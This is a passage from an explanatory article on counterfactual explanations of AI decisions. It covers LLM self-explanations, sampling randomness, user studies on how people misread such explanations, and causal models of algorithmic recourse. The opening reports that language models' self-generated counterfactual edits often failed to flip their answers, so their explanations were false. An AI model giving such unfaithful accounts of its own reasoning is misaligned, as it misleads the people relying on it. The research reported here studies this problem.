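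In another test, the models were asked to list the decisive words first and then edit only those. Their edits became smaller and agreed better with the words that people had marked as important, but they didn't flip the answer more reliably. For Qwen 32B on film reviews, the share of edits that flipped the answer fell from 92% to 82%, so more of its explanations were false.

Both experiments used models well behind those of late 2026, so their success rates may no longer be typical, but the remedy doesn't depend on those rates. One can treat the model's explanation as a suggestion, submit the altered case in a new conversation so that the earlier answer can't influence the next one, and then try smaller changes. If a blood pressure of 110 does give a prediction of low risk, the doctor can try 120 and 130 before repeating the claim. The rest of the prompt also has to stay the same. *Counterfactual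 Self-Reports Are Not Well-Posed* (2026) found that three models gave different accounts of the effect of the same change when only the examples elsewhere in the prompt differed.

### When the answer is partly random

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. At a "temperature" of zero, the sampler always takes the most probable token, so the model gives nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. At higher temperatures, the answer can change even if the prompt stays the same.

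Suppose an employer's model answers "invite" or "reject", and would invite a certain applicant in 40% of runs. The employer runs the CV once, and the model rejects it. Someone then adds chess to the applicant's hobbies, which doesn't change the probabilities, and runs the new version once. There is a 40% chance that this run returns "invite" and the applicant is wrongly told that mentioning chess would have led to an invitation.

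Many repeated runs would expose the mistake, because both versions would get an invitation about 40% of the time. With 100 runs of each version, chance alone could easily make the two rates differ by up to 14 percentage points, and with 1,000 runs of each, by up to 4. *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025) includes a similar safeguard. Before attributing a change in a model's feedback on student essays to gendered words, it compares two sets of feedback on identical essays to see how much the feedback varies anyway.

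Repeated runs show how a change affects the *chance* of an invitation. The applicant may instead want to know whether the model would have invited them on that particular occasion. To answer that, we have to specify what happens to the random draw.

Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, keep the draw the same. Their sampler gives each possible token *t* a random number *U*ₜ from a bell-shaped but lopsided distribution called the Gumbel distribution. It then picks the token with the highest value of

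log *p*ₜ + *U*ₜ

where *p*ₜ is the token's probability. This selects each token exactly as often as its probability requires. To find out what the model would have written after a different prompt, one computes the new probabilities and reuses the old random numbers.

In the employer's case, "reject" has a probability of 0.6 and "invite" 0.4. If the random numbers are 0.2 for "reject" and 0.3 for "invite", the totals are −0.31 and −0.62, and the model rejects the applicant. If a professional certificate raised the probability of "invite" to 0.7, the same random numbers would give totals of −1.00 and −0.06, and the model would invite the applicant. If the number for "reject" had been 1.5, the model would have rejected the applicant with or without the certificate. The table shows how often the model would have invited a rejected applicant, over all the random numbers that lead to a rejection.

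| Addition to the CV | Chance of invitation, before and after | Would have been invited, new draw | Would have been invited, same draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 40%, 40% | 40% | 0% |
| Certificate | 40%, 70% | 70% | 50% |

Keeping the random draw the same gives chess no credit, as "other things equal" seems to require. This method also works for longer texts. Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, then changed the name to Maeve in the first sentence. With new random numbers, the story soon diverged from the original. With the original random numbers, the next sentence was identical, and the story diverged partway through the one after it. They could attribute that divergence to the name because nothing else had changed. They also had the model invent census records. The men and women in these records had the same median income, but when the researchers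 changed a person's sex and kept the random numbers, most men's incomes stayed the same or fell and most women's stayed the same or rose.

Their method needs a record of the sampler's state. In *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) instead work out from the finished text which random numbers could have produced it, draw one such set, and reuse it after changing the model but not the prompt, to see what a given sentence would have been if the altered model had written it. Changes aimed at one thing, such as how the model handles gender, also altered unrelated sentences.

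Beckers (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, thinks all this is unnecessary. To learn what the model might have said to a different prompt, one can give it that prompt, as many times as necessary. This is the "new draw" column. Beckers argues that the designers intend the sampling to be truly random and that the prompt affects every token the model writes, so once the prompt is different, the old draws carry no information about the new ones. The method also works on commercial models whose samplers outsiders can't inspect.

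Beckers has two objections to reusing the Gumbel numbers. First, many other samplers would produce the same probabilities and the same kind of stability but give different counterfactual answers, so the 50% in the table partly reflects the choice of sampler. In one example with three possible outputs, the actual output can't occur after the new prompt, and the other two have chances of 40% and 60%. The Gumbel method changes these to 35% and 65%, although the observation gives no reason to change them. Second, reusing the numbers favours the answer the model actually gave, as *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) also notes. In the certificate example, it raises the chance of a second rejection from 30% to 50%. This bias makes it harder to find changes that lead to a different answer, which a counterfactual explanation needs.

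For most explanations the simpler method is better, provided that one also reruns the original. The CV with chess added was invited in 40% of runs, but so was the unchanged CV, so reporting only the first figure would wrongly suggest that chess might have helped. An honest letter would give both rates: "Our system invited you in 40 of 100 runs with your CV as it was, and in 70 of 100 with the certificate added." To say what would have happened on the day, the employer needs the recorded draw, and it should add that the answer depends on how its sampler works.

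## How people read an explanation of this kind

An explanation can pass every test in the previous sections and still leave its reader with a false belief. "If your salary had been $100,000, you would have got the loan" describes how a model's decision depends on the data in an application. Readers may think it describes what makes someone a good borrower, or that a higher salary is the only way to get the loan. They may also overlook the other features that have to stay the same. Researchers have tested how people understand such explanations, but have paid much more attention to the features mentioned than to those left out.

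### A statement about the model or about the world

In *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems' predictions skew lay users' causal intuitions*, Tešić and Hahn (2022) asked 93 people in the UK and Ireland to advise a friend called Tom, who wanted a higher salary. They considered nine factors. Some plausibly affect pay, such as an advanced degree. Others are more likely to result from high pay, such as renting a penthouse. Still others have little to do with pay, such as owning an office plant.

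A control group of 30 people heard nothing about AI. Another 31 learned that an AI system had used these factors to predict that Tom earned less than £30,000. The remaining 32 also read a counterfactual for each factor, for example that if Tom had owned an office plant, the system would have predicted a salary of at least £30,000. Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly they expected people with an office plant to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom buy one to raise his salary. The recommendation measured causal belief, since plants could be common among well-paid people without raising anyone's pay.

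People who had read the counterfactuals recommended the changes more strongly than either of the other groups. But their ratings of how well the factors predict pay were not significantly higher than those of people who had seen only the prediction. The counterfactuals seem to have changed what readers thought would work. The effect was small, with group membership explaining about 3% of the variation in answers (η² = 0.03). It did not appear for the degree or for working in the public or private sector, perhaps because people already considered these important.

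Every one of these sentences named the AI system, but the shift still occurred. One weakness of the comparison is that the prediction-only group read that they did not know how much each factor affected the system's predictions, while the explanation group learned that each one would have changed the prediction. A plain statement that the system gives weight to office plants might have had the same effect as the "if" sentence.

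Tešić and Hahn then tested a warning on 271 new participants in six groups of about 45. Half of the groups read a note saying that correlation does not show causation. Those among them who saw counterfactuals were also told that the explanations were about correlations the system had found, not about what causes higher salaries. The note appeared on its own page and again before the questions.

The warning lowered the recommendations of people who had read counterfactuals (p = 0.01) to about the level of those who had seen only the prediction. It made no significant difference to the other groups, so it did not simply make everyone more cautious. In the paper's appendix, the warned readers still differed from both control groups, which had never heard of the AI system. The warning therefore seems to cancel the extra effect of the counterfactual, but not the effect of learning that an AI system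 uses a factor. The paper gives no effect size for the warning. Participants also saw it just before each question, where it was more prominent than a line at the bottom of a letter would be.

How much this misreading matters depends on what the model does. A plant would not raise Tom's pay, because the system only predicts pay. A lender's model decides who gets the loan, so changing a feature can secure approval even if that feature has no effect on repayment. The misreading is more dangerous with a medical prediction, because a patient might change something that lowers the predicted risk without affecting the disease.

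### Treating one route as the only one

A counterfactual describes a change that would be enough to alter the outcome, but readers can mistake it for a change they have to make. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos (2025), in *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach*, tested what people do with such advice. Participants played career counsellors to students whose internship applications had failed. Each résumé rated four skills at up to five stars each. Participants could choose up to four courses, each worth one star, from a three-semester timetable. The students were short of money and at risk of eviction, so they needed to reapply successfully as early as possible. Participants earned a larger bonus for faster successful plans.

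Some rejections came with a counterfactual, an example of star ratings that would have succeeded. Others came with *reason codes*, a list of the three most important skills in order, like the lists lenders already give people with their credit scores. The timetable was not an input to the model. Half of the timetables let a student follow the counterfactual in two semesters. With the other half, following it took three, although one of the seven successful plans took only two.

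Two further experiments compared reason codes with a bar chart of the skills' weights and with a pair of counterfactuals. Each experiment had about 100 participants, who used both kinds of explanation. The semester averages cover only successful plans, all of which took two or three semesters.

| Experiment | Explanation | Successful plans | Semesters, suitable timetable | Semesters, unsuitable timetable |
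|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One counterfactual | 78.5% | 2.00 | 2.90 |
| 1 | Reason codes | 77.2% | 2.08 | 2.47 |
| 2 | Bar chart | 81.0% | 2.09 | 2.62 |
| 2 | Reason codes | 79.2% | 2.06 | 2.52 |
| 3 | Two counterfactuals | 88.1% | 2.00 | 2.95 |
| 3 | Reason codes | 72.3% | 2.01 | 2.36 |

In the first experiment, the two explanations led to about the same number of successes. But when the timetable was unsuitable, about nine in ten of the successful plans based on a counterfactual took the full three semesters, compared with roughly half of those based on reason codes (r = 0.61, a large effect). Most participants followed the counterfactual closely. With reason codes, participants thought about timing more often, and many turned to the second most important skill when courses in the first came too late.

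The researchers built the conflict with the timetable into the task, so the experiment shows that a counterfactual can mislead people in this way, but not how often it does. They argue that such conflicts are common in real life because no model has complete information about an applicant's circumstances. The averages leave out failures. In the third experiment, reason codes led to faster plans, but 28% of the plans based on them failed, compared with 12% of those based on the pair of counterfactuals. Someone who needs to avoid another rejection might sensibly choose the counterfactuals, despite the slower plans. The participants were also planning for fictional students, so they may have taken less care than people planning for themselves.

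About three quarters of the participants preferred counterfactuals to reason codes, mostly because counterfactuals were more specific. Similarly, participants in *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) rated explanations with explicit steps as more actionable than counterfactuals. These ratings are a poor guide to wording, because the specific advice that people liked also kept many students waiting an extra semester.

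### Applying an explanation to new cases

If people learn how a model works from counterfactuals, they should become better at predicting its other decisions. Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022), in *Features of Explainability*, tested this with 127 people and a simulated app that judges whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. The app used five facts: units drunk, body weight, length of the drinking period, sex, and whether the person had eaten. Participants judged 40 cases with feedback after each, then 40 new cases without feedback.

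One group's feedback included counterfactuals, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units instead of 4. Another group read a causal version, that John was over the limit because he drank 4 units. A control group read only that he was over the limit. Across both sets of cases, the counterfactual group was right 63.6% of the time, the causal group 61.4% and the control group 59.0%. Only the difference between the counterfactual and control groups was significant, so counterfactuals helped a little, but not clearly more than causal explanations. But the counterfactual group was more satisfied with its explanations and trusted the app more than the causal group did.

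Other experiments found that counterfactuals did not help people predict outcomes, or even made their predictions worse. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) reports preliminary results in which people given counterfactuals may have predicted outcomes less well than people given no explanation. It suggests that the counterfactuals drew attention to the features a person can act on and away from the rest. This could explain the conflicting results, because Warren and colleagues gave each of the five features, including sex, the same number of explanations.

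Röber, Goedhart and colleagues (2026), in *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, gave 236 people a harder task. An AI estimated house prices from ten features, twice as many as the drivers' app used. Participants saw either no explanation, importance scores, a single counterfactual, or a counterfactual with a range of values for each feature. They later had to predict the AI's price for new houses, instead of choosing between two answers, and no group did significantly better than the others.

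When people estimated a house's true price with the AI's figure and any explanation in front of them, those given ranges did make smaller errors than those given no explanation. The improvement with a single counterfactual fell just short of significance (p = 0.079). Röber and colleagues found no significant difference between ranges and single counterfactuals, so their data don't establish their claim that ranges are superior.

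*Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) gives better evidence for ranges because it compares them directly with exact values. In its study, 252 people saw loan decisions, each explained with either exact values, such as an income of $1,000, or ranges, such as an income between $1,000 and $1,500. People who saw ranges did better on twelve questions about the decisions and were more confident in their answers. Whether the explanation was presented as numbers, sentences or a picture made no significant difference to understanding. A reader can apply a range to many applicants but learns little from an exact value about an applicant who doesn't match it. These participants saw explanations alongside the decisions, while those who predicted the AI's house prices had to rely on what they remembered from other houses.

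How much a counterfactual helps also seems to depend on the task. In the thesis *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, counterfactuals led to more accurate answers than causal explanations when people made their own decisions, but not when they predicted the AI's. Even for their own decisions, counterfactuals helped only when the AI was correct. Someone can therefore use a counterfactual well in one case without having learned how the model would treat anyone else.

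### Features that the sentence leaves out

None of these experiments asked readers whether they thought the features the explanation didn't mention had stayed the same. Warren and colleagues changed exactly one feature in each counterfactual, so each one was true with everything else held fixed. But the cases participants judged afterwards were new people who could differ in every respect, so the results don't show whether anyone had noticed that the other features were held fixed.

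In the internship experiments, a minority of participants followed only part of the counterfactual and tried to make up for the rest with courses in other skills. One reasoned that a higher rating in geometry would compensate for a lower one in statistics. Others assumed that the skill with the largest recommended increase was the most important. Neither inference is safe, because one star in the most heavily weighted skill counted as much as four in the least heavily weighted, and the counterfactual did not show this.

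These people knew that they were departing from the example. An applicant who spends savings after reading a letter about salary may not realise that they are doing the same. An experiment could test this with the loan rule from the first section. One group would read "You would have received the loan if your salary had been $100,000", and another would read the same sentence with "and your balance had stayed at $25,000" added. Both groups would then be asked whether, based on the letter, an applicant who reaches that salary but withdraws $5,000 can be sure of a loan. The correct answer is no, and if more people in the second group gave it, the added words would be worth including.

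### Choosing the words

The evidence supports telling readers that an explanation is about the model, but it is stronger for an explicit warning than for the phrase "our model would have approved you". Tešić and Hahn named the AI system in all their counterfactuals, so they did not test whether naming it helps. They did test the warning about correlation, and it worked for salary predictions. A lender would have to adapt the warning, because loan applicants need to know that the model's criteria affect the decision but may not be what makes people repay.

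The meaning of a counterfactual explanation depends on what stays fixed, which is a reason to list it, but these experiments did not test whether such a list helps readers. Two formats come close to one. The first gives a range for every feature, showing how far each may move. Röber and colleagues found that these ranges increased people's reliance on the AI, but not when three of the ten features were hidden. The second is a table of the original and altered files, which includes the unchanged values. Participants in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) saw such tables with the changes highlighted, but they only rated the explanations and were not tested on which values had to stay the same.

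Several experiments support offering more than one counterfactual. An earlier loan study by Bove and colleagues, summarised by VanNostrand and colleagues, found that people understood several counterfactuals better than one. The nearest counterfactual is often not the one people want. In a pilot with 20 people, *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) found that it matched their preference only 63.81% of the time.

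The alternatives have to differ in ways that matter to the reader. In the internship experiment, when only one of the two counterfactuals suited the timetable, successful plans took 2.13 semesters on average, compared with 2.34 with reason codes. When neither suited it, people still tended to follow one of them. It may therefore help to tell readers that other combinations could work too, though the experiment did not test whether it does.

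For the applicant in the first section, a letter along these lines would combine all three:

"Our model refused your application. It would have approved you if your salary had been $100,000 and your balance still $25,000, or if your balance had been $30,000 and your salary still $75,000. Other combinations may also work. These figures describe how our model decides, not what makes people able to repay a loan."

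None of these experiments tested a letter that combines all of this. Such a letter is also several times as long as the original sentence, and Tešić and Hahn caution that more complex explanations can take longer to process and leave people less satisfied.

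## Allowing for features that change as a consequence

An applicant who gets a raise may not end up with the altered file that the lender's model approved, because other features can change with the salary. Predicting the applicant's new file requires a second model that describes what determines people's features.

### Predicting one person's features after an action

Researchers usually write this second model as a structural causal model, with an equation that determines each feature from other features and from unobserved factors, such as habits or family circumstances. A probability distribution describes how the unobserved factors vary from person to person. The equations work in one direction only. If income appears in the equation for spending, changing someone's income changes their spending, but changing their spending does not change their income. The causal graph is a diagram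 of these equations, with an arrow from each feature to the features it directly affects.

Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026), in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, give a small example. A lender grants a loan if income minus spending is at least 1, in arbitrary units. An applicant with an income of 1 and spending of 0.5 has a difference of only 0.5, so the lender refuses. The applicant's spending follows the equation

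spending = *a* × income + *u*

where *a* is the amount by which spending rises for each extra unit of income, and *u* stands for everything else that affects this person's spending. Someone who holds spending fixed would recommend a raise of 0.5, which brings the difference to exactly 1.

Suppose that *a* is 0.5. Three steps, which come from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, predict what the raise would do:

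1. Infer the unobserved factors. Spending is 0.5, and *a* × income is also 0.5, so *u* is 0 for this applicant.
2. Set the chosen feature. Income becomes 1.5, whatever its own equation would have produced.
3. Recompute the rest. Spending becomes 0.5 × 1.5 + 0, or 0.75.

The new difference is 0.75, and the lender refuses again. In general, a raise of *r* adds *r* to income and *ar* to spending, so the difference becomes 0.5 + (1 − *a*)*r*, which reaches 1 when *r* is 0.5 / (1 − *a*). If *a* is 0.5, the applicant needs a raise of 1, which brings income to 2 and spending to 1.

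| Extra spending per unit of income (*a*) | Difference after a raise of 0.5 | Raise needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.875 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 0.9 | 0.55 | 5.00 |
| 1 | 0.50 | No raise is enough |

When *a* is above 1, every raise makes the application worse. The fixed-feature advice is right only in the first row, where income doesn't affect spending. The fixed-feature figure is too low here, whereas it was too high under the $225,000 loan rule because savings grew with salary. A figure that is too low is more harmful because the applicant makes the change and still doesn't get the loan.

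Looking up people who have already made the change but otherwise match the applicant, instead of using the equations, can give the wrong answer. Plečko and colleagues show this with another example, in which the model approves anyone who has at least three of four yes/no features. The applicant has none and plans to acquire the first and the fourth. The second will stay absent. The third depends on the first, and half of the people in this applicant's position would gain it along with the first, so the plan has a 50% chance of success. But the model refuses everyone in the data who has only the first and fourth features, so the lookup gives a chance of zero. This happens because the lookup matches people on the old value of the third feature, which the plan may change. The three steps avoid this error by carrying over the applicant's unobserved factors instead of the old values.

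### When acting on a counterfactual guarantees the new decision

Karimi and colleagues worked out when a person can safely treat a counterfactual as a list of things to do. Suppose someone makes exactly the changes listed in the counterfactual. They are guaranteed to end up with the counterfactual file, and so with the new decision, if and only if none of the changed features affects any feature outside the list. The proof excludes special cases, such as an effect that happens to be zero over the range in question. Without the guarantee, the changes may still succeed. For example, a raise to $100,000 is more than enough under the $225,000 rule, because it also increases savings, which help meet the rule.

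An applicant can restore the guarantee by holding the affected features at their old values. But the usual distance measures count this effort as zero, because a feature that stays at 0.5 has not changed in the applicant's file.

Karimi and colleagues therefore search over actions instead of files. For each possible action, they run the three steps and check whether the lender's model would approve the predicted file. Of the actions that pass, they keep the one that takes the least effort, counting only what the person does and not the changes that follow from it. If the equations are correct, the result is never worse than making the changes listed in a counterfactual, because the search also considers that action.

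One test used four features from the German Credit data: gender, age, loan amount and repayment period. A 32-year-old man had asked for $1,938 over 24 months, and the model classed him as a risky customer. A search that held his other features fixed produced a plan to wait six years, until he was 38. A search over actions, which allowed for the effect of one change on other features, produced a plan to wait one year and ask for $800 less. According to the equations used in the test, this would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. The second plan took 42% less effort, measured by dividing each change by the range of the feature and adding the results. For 50 people with unfavourable predictions, the fixed-feature plans took on average 39% more effort than the plans from the search over actions when the lender used a logistic regression, and 65% more when it used a decision tree.

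These figures depend on equations that the researchers fitted to the data by linear regression and then treated as true. They show how much using knock-on effects could reduce the measured cost if the fitted effects are real, but nobody tested this by following the advice. The cost measure also leaves out what the loan is for, and an applicant who needs $1,938 may not regard a loan of $1,138 as a success.

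The second step, setting a feature to a value, cancels the effect of everything that normally influences that feature, but not every action does this. Karimi and colleagues give the example of someone who borrows money from family to increase a bank balance but keeps saving part of each pay cheque. The borrowed money adds to the balance while the saving continues. But a farmer who builds a climate-controlled greenhouse does cancel the effect of altitude on temperature.

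The choice can decide the outcome. Suppose that the applicant with an income of 1 gets a raise of 0.5 and also cancels a subscription worth 0.2. If we set spending to 0.3, the difference is 1.2 and the lender approves. But cancelling a subscription doesn't stop spending from rising with income. The raise increases spending to 0.75 and the cancellation reduces it to 0.55, so the difference is 0.95 and the lender refuses.

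### Actions that move several features at once

A new job can raise someone's income and also reset their length of employment. Suppose a lender adds income in thousands to twice the number of years in the current job, and requires a total of at least 60. An applicant who earns 45,000 and has been in the job for six years scores 57. "If your income had been 48,000, you would have got the loan" is true if the years in the job stay fixed, as they would with a raise from the current employer. If the applicant instead moves to a new job that pays 48,000, the years reset to zero and the score falls to 48. The new job would have to pay 60,000 for the applicant to qualify.

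Adding an arrow from income to length of employment would not fix this, because one action changes both features, and earning more doesn't by itself shorten anyone's employment. Karimi and colleagues leave such actions to later work. In simple cases, a modeller can make the action a variable, with arrows to everything it changes. The letter can then name the action, as in "a raise to 48 from your present employer".

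Records that follow the same people over time show which changes tend to happen together. Asemota and Hooker (2024), in *Longitudinal Counterfactual Explanations*, compare the changes in a counterfactual with changes in real people's records. They score the counterfactual by its average distance from the most similar observed changes, giving more weight to features that rarely change. A counterfactual that asks someone to change profession and also lengthen their time in their current job scores badly, since nobody in the records has done both.

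The researchers tested this on hospital records with 1,350 features, where a model predicted acute respiratory failure from data taken at admission. The records also contained measurements from four hours later, which showed how patients had changed. When the search could alter any feature, 74% of its counterfactuals altered something that had not changed for any patient in the data, and about half altered a feature such as religion or hospital ward. Fewer than a third of patients got at least one counterfactual that the researchers considered plausible. When the search could alter only vital signs, every counterfactual was plausible, but it found counterfactuals for only 120 of 229 patients.

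In a second test they built the measure into the search, using census data on income. The data did not follow people over time, so they simulated people growing older, changing careers and sometimes gaining a qualification. For a target income of $50,000, an ordinary search produced the desired prediction 93% of the time, but 84% of its counterfactuals altered features such as race or nationality. For one 33-year-old black woman, the counterfactual was a white, married "husband" still listed as female. The search with the new measure altered none of these features, as expected, since nobody in the simulation had changed them. Its success rate fell to 53%, and 22% of people got no successful counterfactual. For an easier target of $30,000, the success rates were 96% for the ordinary search and 90% with the new measure.

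A record of past changes is therefore good evidence of which combinations of features don't occur, but weaker evidence of what an action would do. Asemota and Hooker point out that such records don't show whether people made the changes on purpose, and that changes may differ once people make them on a lender's advice.

### When nobody knows the equations

All of these calculations depend on having the right equations, and collecting more data may not be enough to find them. Plečko and colleagues show this with two models that always produce the same data. To make their example concrete, suppose a lender requires a score of at least 1 on a test of financial knowledge, and applicants can take a course first. Without the course, a person's score is *u*, which follows a symmetrical bell curve centred on 0. With the course, the score is 1 + *u* in the first model and 1 − *u* in the second.

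An applicant who hasn't taken the course scores 0.5, so *u* is 0.5. According to the first model, taking the course would raise the score to 1.5 and the lender would approve, but according to the second, the score would stay at 0.5 and the lender would refuse.

Even a randomised trial can't show which model is right. Both predict an average score of 0 without the course and 1 with it, with the same spread in both groups. The models differ only in whether the people who do well without the course are also the ones who do well with it, and a trial can't show this because each participant is in only one group. Testing the same people before and after the course would help only if their unobserved factors stayed the same.

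Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2020), in *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge*, had used a similar pair to prove that if the features a person acts on affect other features, nobody can in general guarantee recourse without knowing the true equations. This holds regardless of how much data they have or what kind.

In practice, modellers deal with this by assuming a form for the equations. They often assume that unobserved factors are added on, as in 1 + *u*. This assumption rules out the second model and implies that the applicant would get a loan, although the data support both models equally. It may well be reasonable for a course, but anyone who relies on it should be able to justify it.

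The same paper proposes two ways to give a probability of success instead of a guarantee. The first still assumes that unobserved factors enter each equation as an added term, but it averages over many equations that fit the data and requires a larger safety margin where their predictions differ. The second makes no assumption about the form of the equations. It estimates how an action works on average for people similar to the applicant, so the result may be wrong for the individual. Both require a known causal graph. In the paper's simulations, methods that relied on a single fitted set of equations often recommended actions that failed or required more effort than necessary.

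### Hidden common causes

The three steps become less reliable when an unobserved factor affects two features. Suppose that 90% of people with a permanent job contract have savings, compared with 40% of people without one. A permanent contract might lead an applicant who has neither to build up savings. But wealthy parents may both help their children find permanent jobs and give them money, in which case the contract does not cause part of the gap.

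von Kügelgen, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Recourse in Partially and Fully Confounded Settings Through Bounding Counterfactual Effects*, calculate how far such uncertainty can go. With two yes/no features, there are only four ways in which a person's savings can respond to a contract: the person always has savings, never has them, has them only with a contract, or has them only without one. The method considers every mixture of these four types that fits the data and finds the lowest and highest result that any of them allows.

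The applicant has no contract and no savings, so they either never save or save only with a contract. If there is no hidden common cause, each type is equally common among people with and without contracts. The applicant's two possible types then make up 60% of everyone. Those who save only with a contract make up at least 50% of everyone, because 40% of people save without a contract and 90% save with one. The chance that a contract would lead the applicant to save is therefore between 50/60, or 83%, and 100%. If there may be a hidden common cause, the types can be distributed differently in the two groups, and the chance could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

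A range that wide gives no information about savings, but advice is sometimes still possible. The lender's decision depends on the score, and the contract itself may add enough points for approval with or without savings. Von Kügelgen and colleagues suggest recommending the action that takes the least effort among those for which the lower bound on the average score is above the threshold. This still guarantees success only on average. Knowing which pairs of features share a hidden cause can also narrow the range, but makes it harder to compute.

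The method works only for features with a limited number of values, and the number of response types grows quickly. A feature with three possible values and two causes, each also with three values, has 19,683 response types.

### When the direction of an effect is uncertain

So far, income has affected spending. It could also be the other way round, for example if people with high costs work longer hours. A correlation between two features has no direction, and if Plečko and colleagues' example has *a* at 0.5, the same data fit equally well with an equation in which each extra unit of spending raises income by 0.4. The two graphs lead to different advice for the same applicant:

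| Action | Needed if income affects spending | Needed if spending affects income |
|---|---|---|
| Raise income only | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Cut spending only | 0.50 | 0.83 |

If cutting spending by one unit takes as much effort as raising income by one unit, the easiest plan is to cut spending by 0.5 under the first graph and to raise income by 0.5 under the second. Each plan fails if the other graph is correct.

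Li, Sinnott and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Recourse under Causal Graph Ambiguity*, describe the same difficulty for a mortgage applicant when it is unclear whether savings reduce debt or debt prevents saving. They list all the causal graphs consistent with the data, fit equations to each, and look for the easiest action that works under all of them. Because this can leave many people without advice, they also tried requiring the action to work under only a set share of the graphs.

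They tested both versions on simulated people, for whom they knew the true equations. A chain of 20 features gave 20 possible graphs. The strict version found an action for 341 of 1,000 people, and the action actually worked for 251 of them. When an action had to work under only 80% of the graphs, 436 people got one, but it worked for only 184. This looser rule lets an action fail under up to four of the 20 graphs, and the true graph can be one of them. All 436 actions had passed a fresh check against the fitted models that produced them, so that check did not reveal the problem.

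In a simulated loan study with eight possible causal graphs, applicants could not change their savings directly. The strict version produced advice for only 19 of 1,000 applicants. The looser rule, which required success in only half of the graphs, produced advice for 202, and more applicants actually succeeded. Both versions assume that the true graph is among those listed and that there are no hidden common causes.

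In the mortgage example, the action that worked under both graphs was setting savings *and* debt. Similarly, the applicant with an income of 1 can get a raise of 0.5 and hold spending at 0.5. Income minus spending is then 1, whichever feature affects the other. Ceteris paribus advice therefore has an advantage when nobody knows the graph, provided the letter specifies what must stay fixed and the applicant can keep it fixed.

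### Changing the past instead

The three steps keep a person's unobserved factors as they were and override the equation for one feature. An alternative, which philosophers call backtracking, is to keep every equation and suppose that something earlier had been different. *Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) gives this a general mathematical form for structural causal models.

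Their example has three variables, which one can read as education, income and credit score:

- education = *u*₁
- income = education + *u*₂
- credit score = education + income + *u*₃

Someone has an education of 1, an income of 2 and a credit score of 2, so the unobserved factors are 1, 1 and −1. What would the credit score have been with an income of 3? An intervention sets income to 3 and leaves education alone. Backtracking has to explain how the income came to be 3, and there are many ways to do so:

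| How income came to be 3 | Education | Credit score |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking: other influences on income were different | 1 | 3 |
| Backtracking: education was different | 2 | 4 |
| Backtracking: half of each | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The choice among the last three rows depends on how easily each unobserved factor could have been different. If both could have varied equally easily, "half of each" is the most likely.

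When education is different, the credit score rises by two points, but income directly accounts for only one of them. The explanation "If your income had been 3, your credit score would have been 4" therefore attributes an effect of education to income without mentioning education.

Readers may still understand a sentence this way. Von Kügelgen and colleagues cite experiments in which people were more likely to backtrack when asked about the causes of an imagined change, while most did not backtrack when asked directly about its effects. A letter that begins "if your income had been higher" doesn't make clear whether to think about causes or effects. Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider both readings legitimate for different purposes, and accept that interventions are the right choice for recourse. An applicant can look for a raise but can't change their past education. Backtracking is better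 suited to diagnosis, where someone wants to know what would have had to be different earlier for the file to look as it does in the counterfactual. The method of Wachter and colleagues holds all the other features fixed, so it neither models an intervention's effects nor backtracks.

### Race and gender as single features

Some features may be inseparable from the rest of a person's life. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) discusses Nora, whose mortgage application an algorithm has refused. We can easily imagine the change in "If Nora's annual income had been $60,000, she would have received the loan." But "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied the loan" requires us to imagine the same Nora with a different race and everything else unchanged.

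Whether it makes sense to change Nora's race and keep everything else the same depends on what race is. If races don't exist, as some philosophers hold, there is nothing to change. Others think race is real but social, the product of history and unequal power. On that view, Nora's race is bound up with how people have treated her and the opportunities she has had, so it is doubtful that one could change it alone. Treating race as a separate attribute fits best with the view that it is a biological trait like skin colour, a view that Kasirzadeh and Smart reject as scientifically outdated. They think similar arguments apply to gender.

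Kasirzadeh and Smart argue that the difficulty remains even if we change only how others perceive someone's race, as a researcher does by putting a different name on a CV, because people also disagree about what they are perceiving. A causal model doesn't remove the difficulty either, because whoever builds it still has to decide which parts of Nora's life depend on her race and should change with it. Kasirzadeh and Smart recommend that anyone who uses such a counterfactual first state what they take race to be, whom they consulted about it, why they count a world where only Nora's race differs as similar to ours, and whether another method would change the answer.

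Their argument is strongest against claims about Nora's life. It does not rule out a narrower claim about the lender's model, because changing the entry for race in a file and rerunning the model still shows whether that change alone alters the decision. Even if the decision stays the same, race may still have affected Nora's application, because her address, savings and employment history may all reflect how others have treated her. The lender can then write "our model would have made the same decision with a different entry under race", but it has no grounds for writing "you would not have got the loan if you had been white".

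## Allowing for what changes before the person reapplies

The three steps in the previous section predict what a raise would do if the applicant's unobserved factors stay as they were on the day of the refusal. But people reapply weeks or years later. By then they may be under more stress, prices may have risen, and the lender may have replaced its model. Any of these changes can make the advice fail, even if the original explanation was true.

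### Retaking an exam

Plečko and colleagues illustrate the problem with a university exam. A student's score depends on whether they went to office hours, where teaching assistants help with the course, and on three unobserved factors:

score = office hours + 2 × ability − stress + sleep

Office hours count as 1 if the student went and 0 if not, and a score of 1 is enough to pass. Each unobserved factor follows a bell curve across students, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

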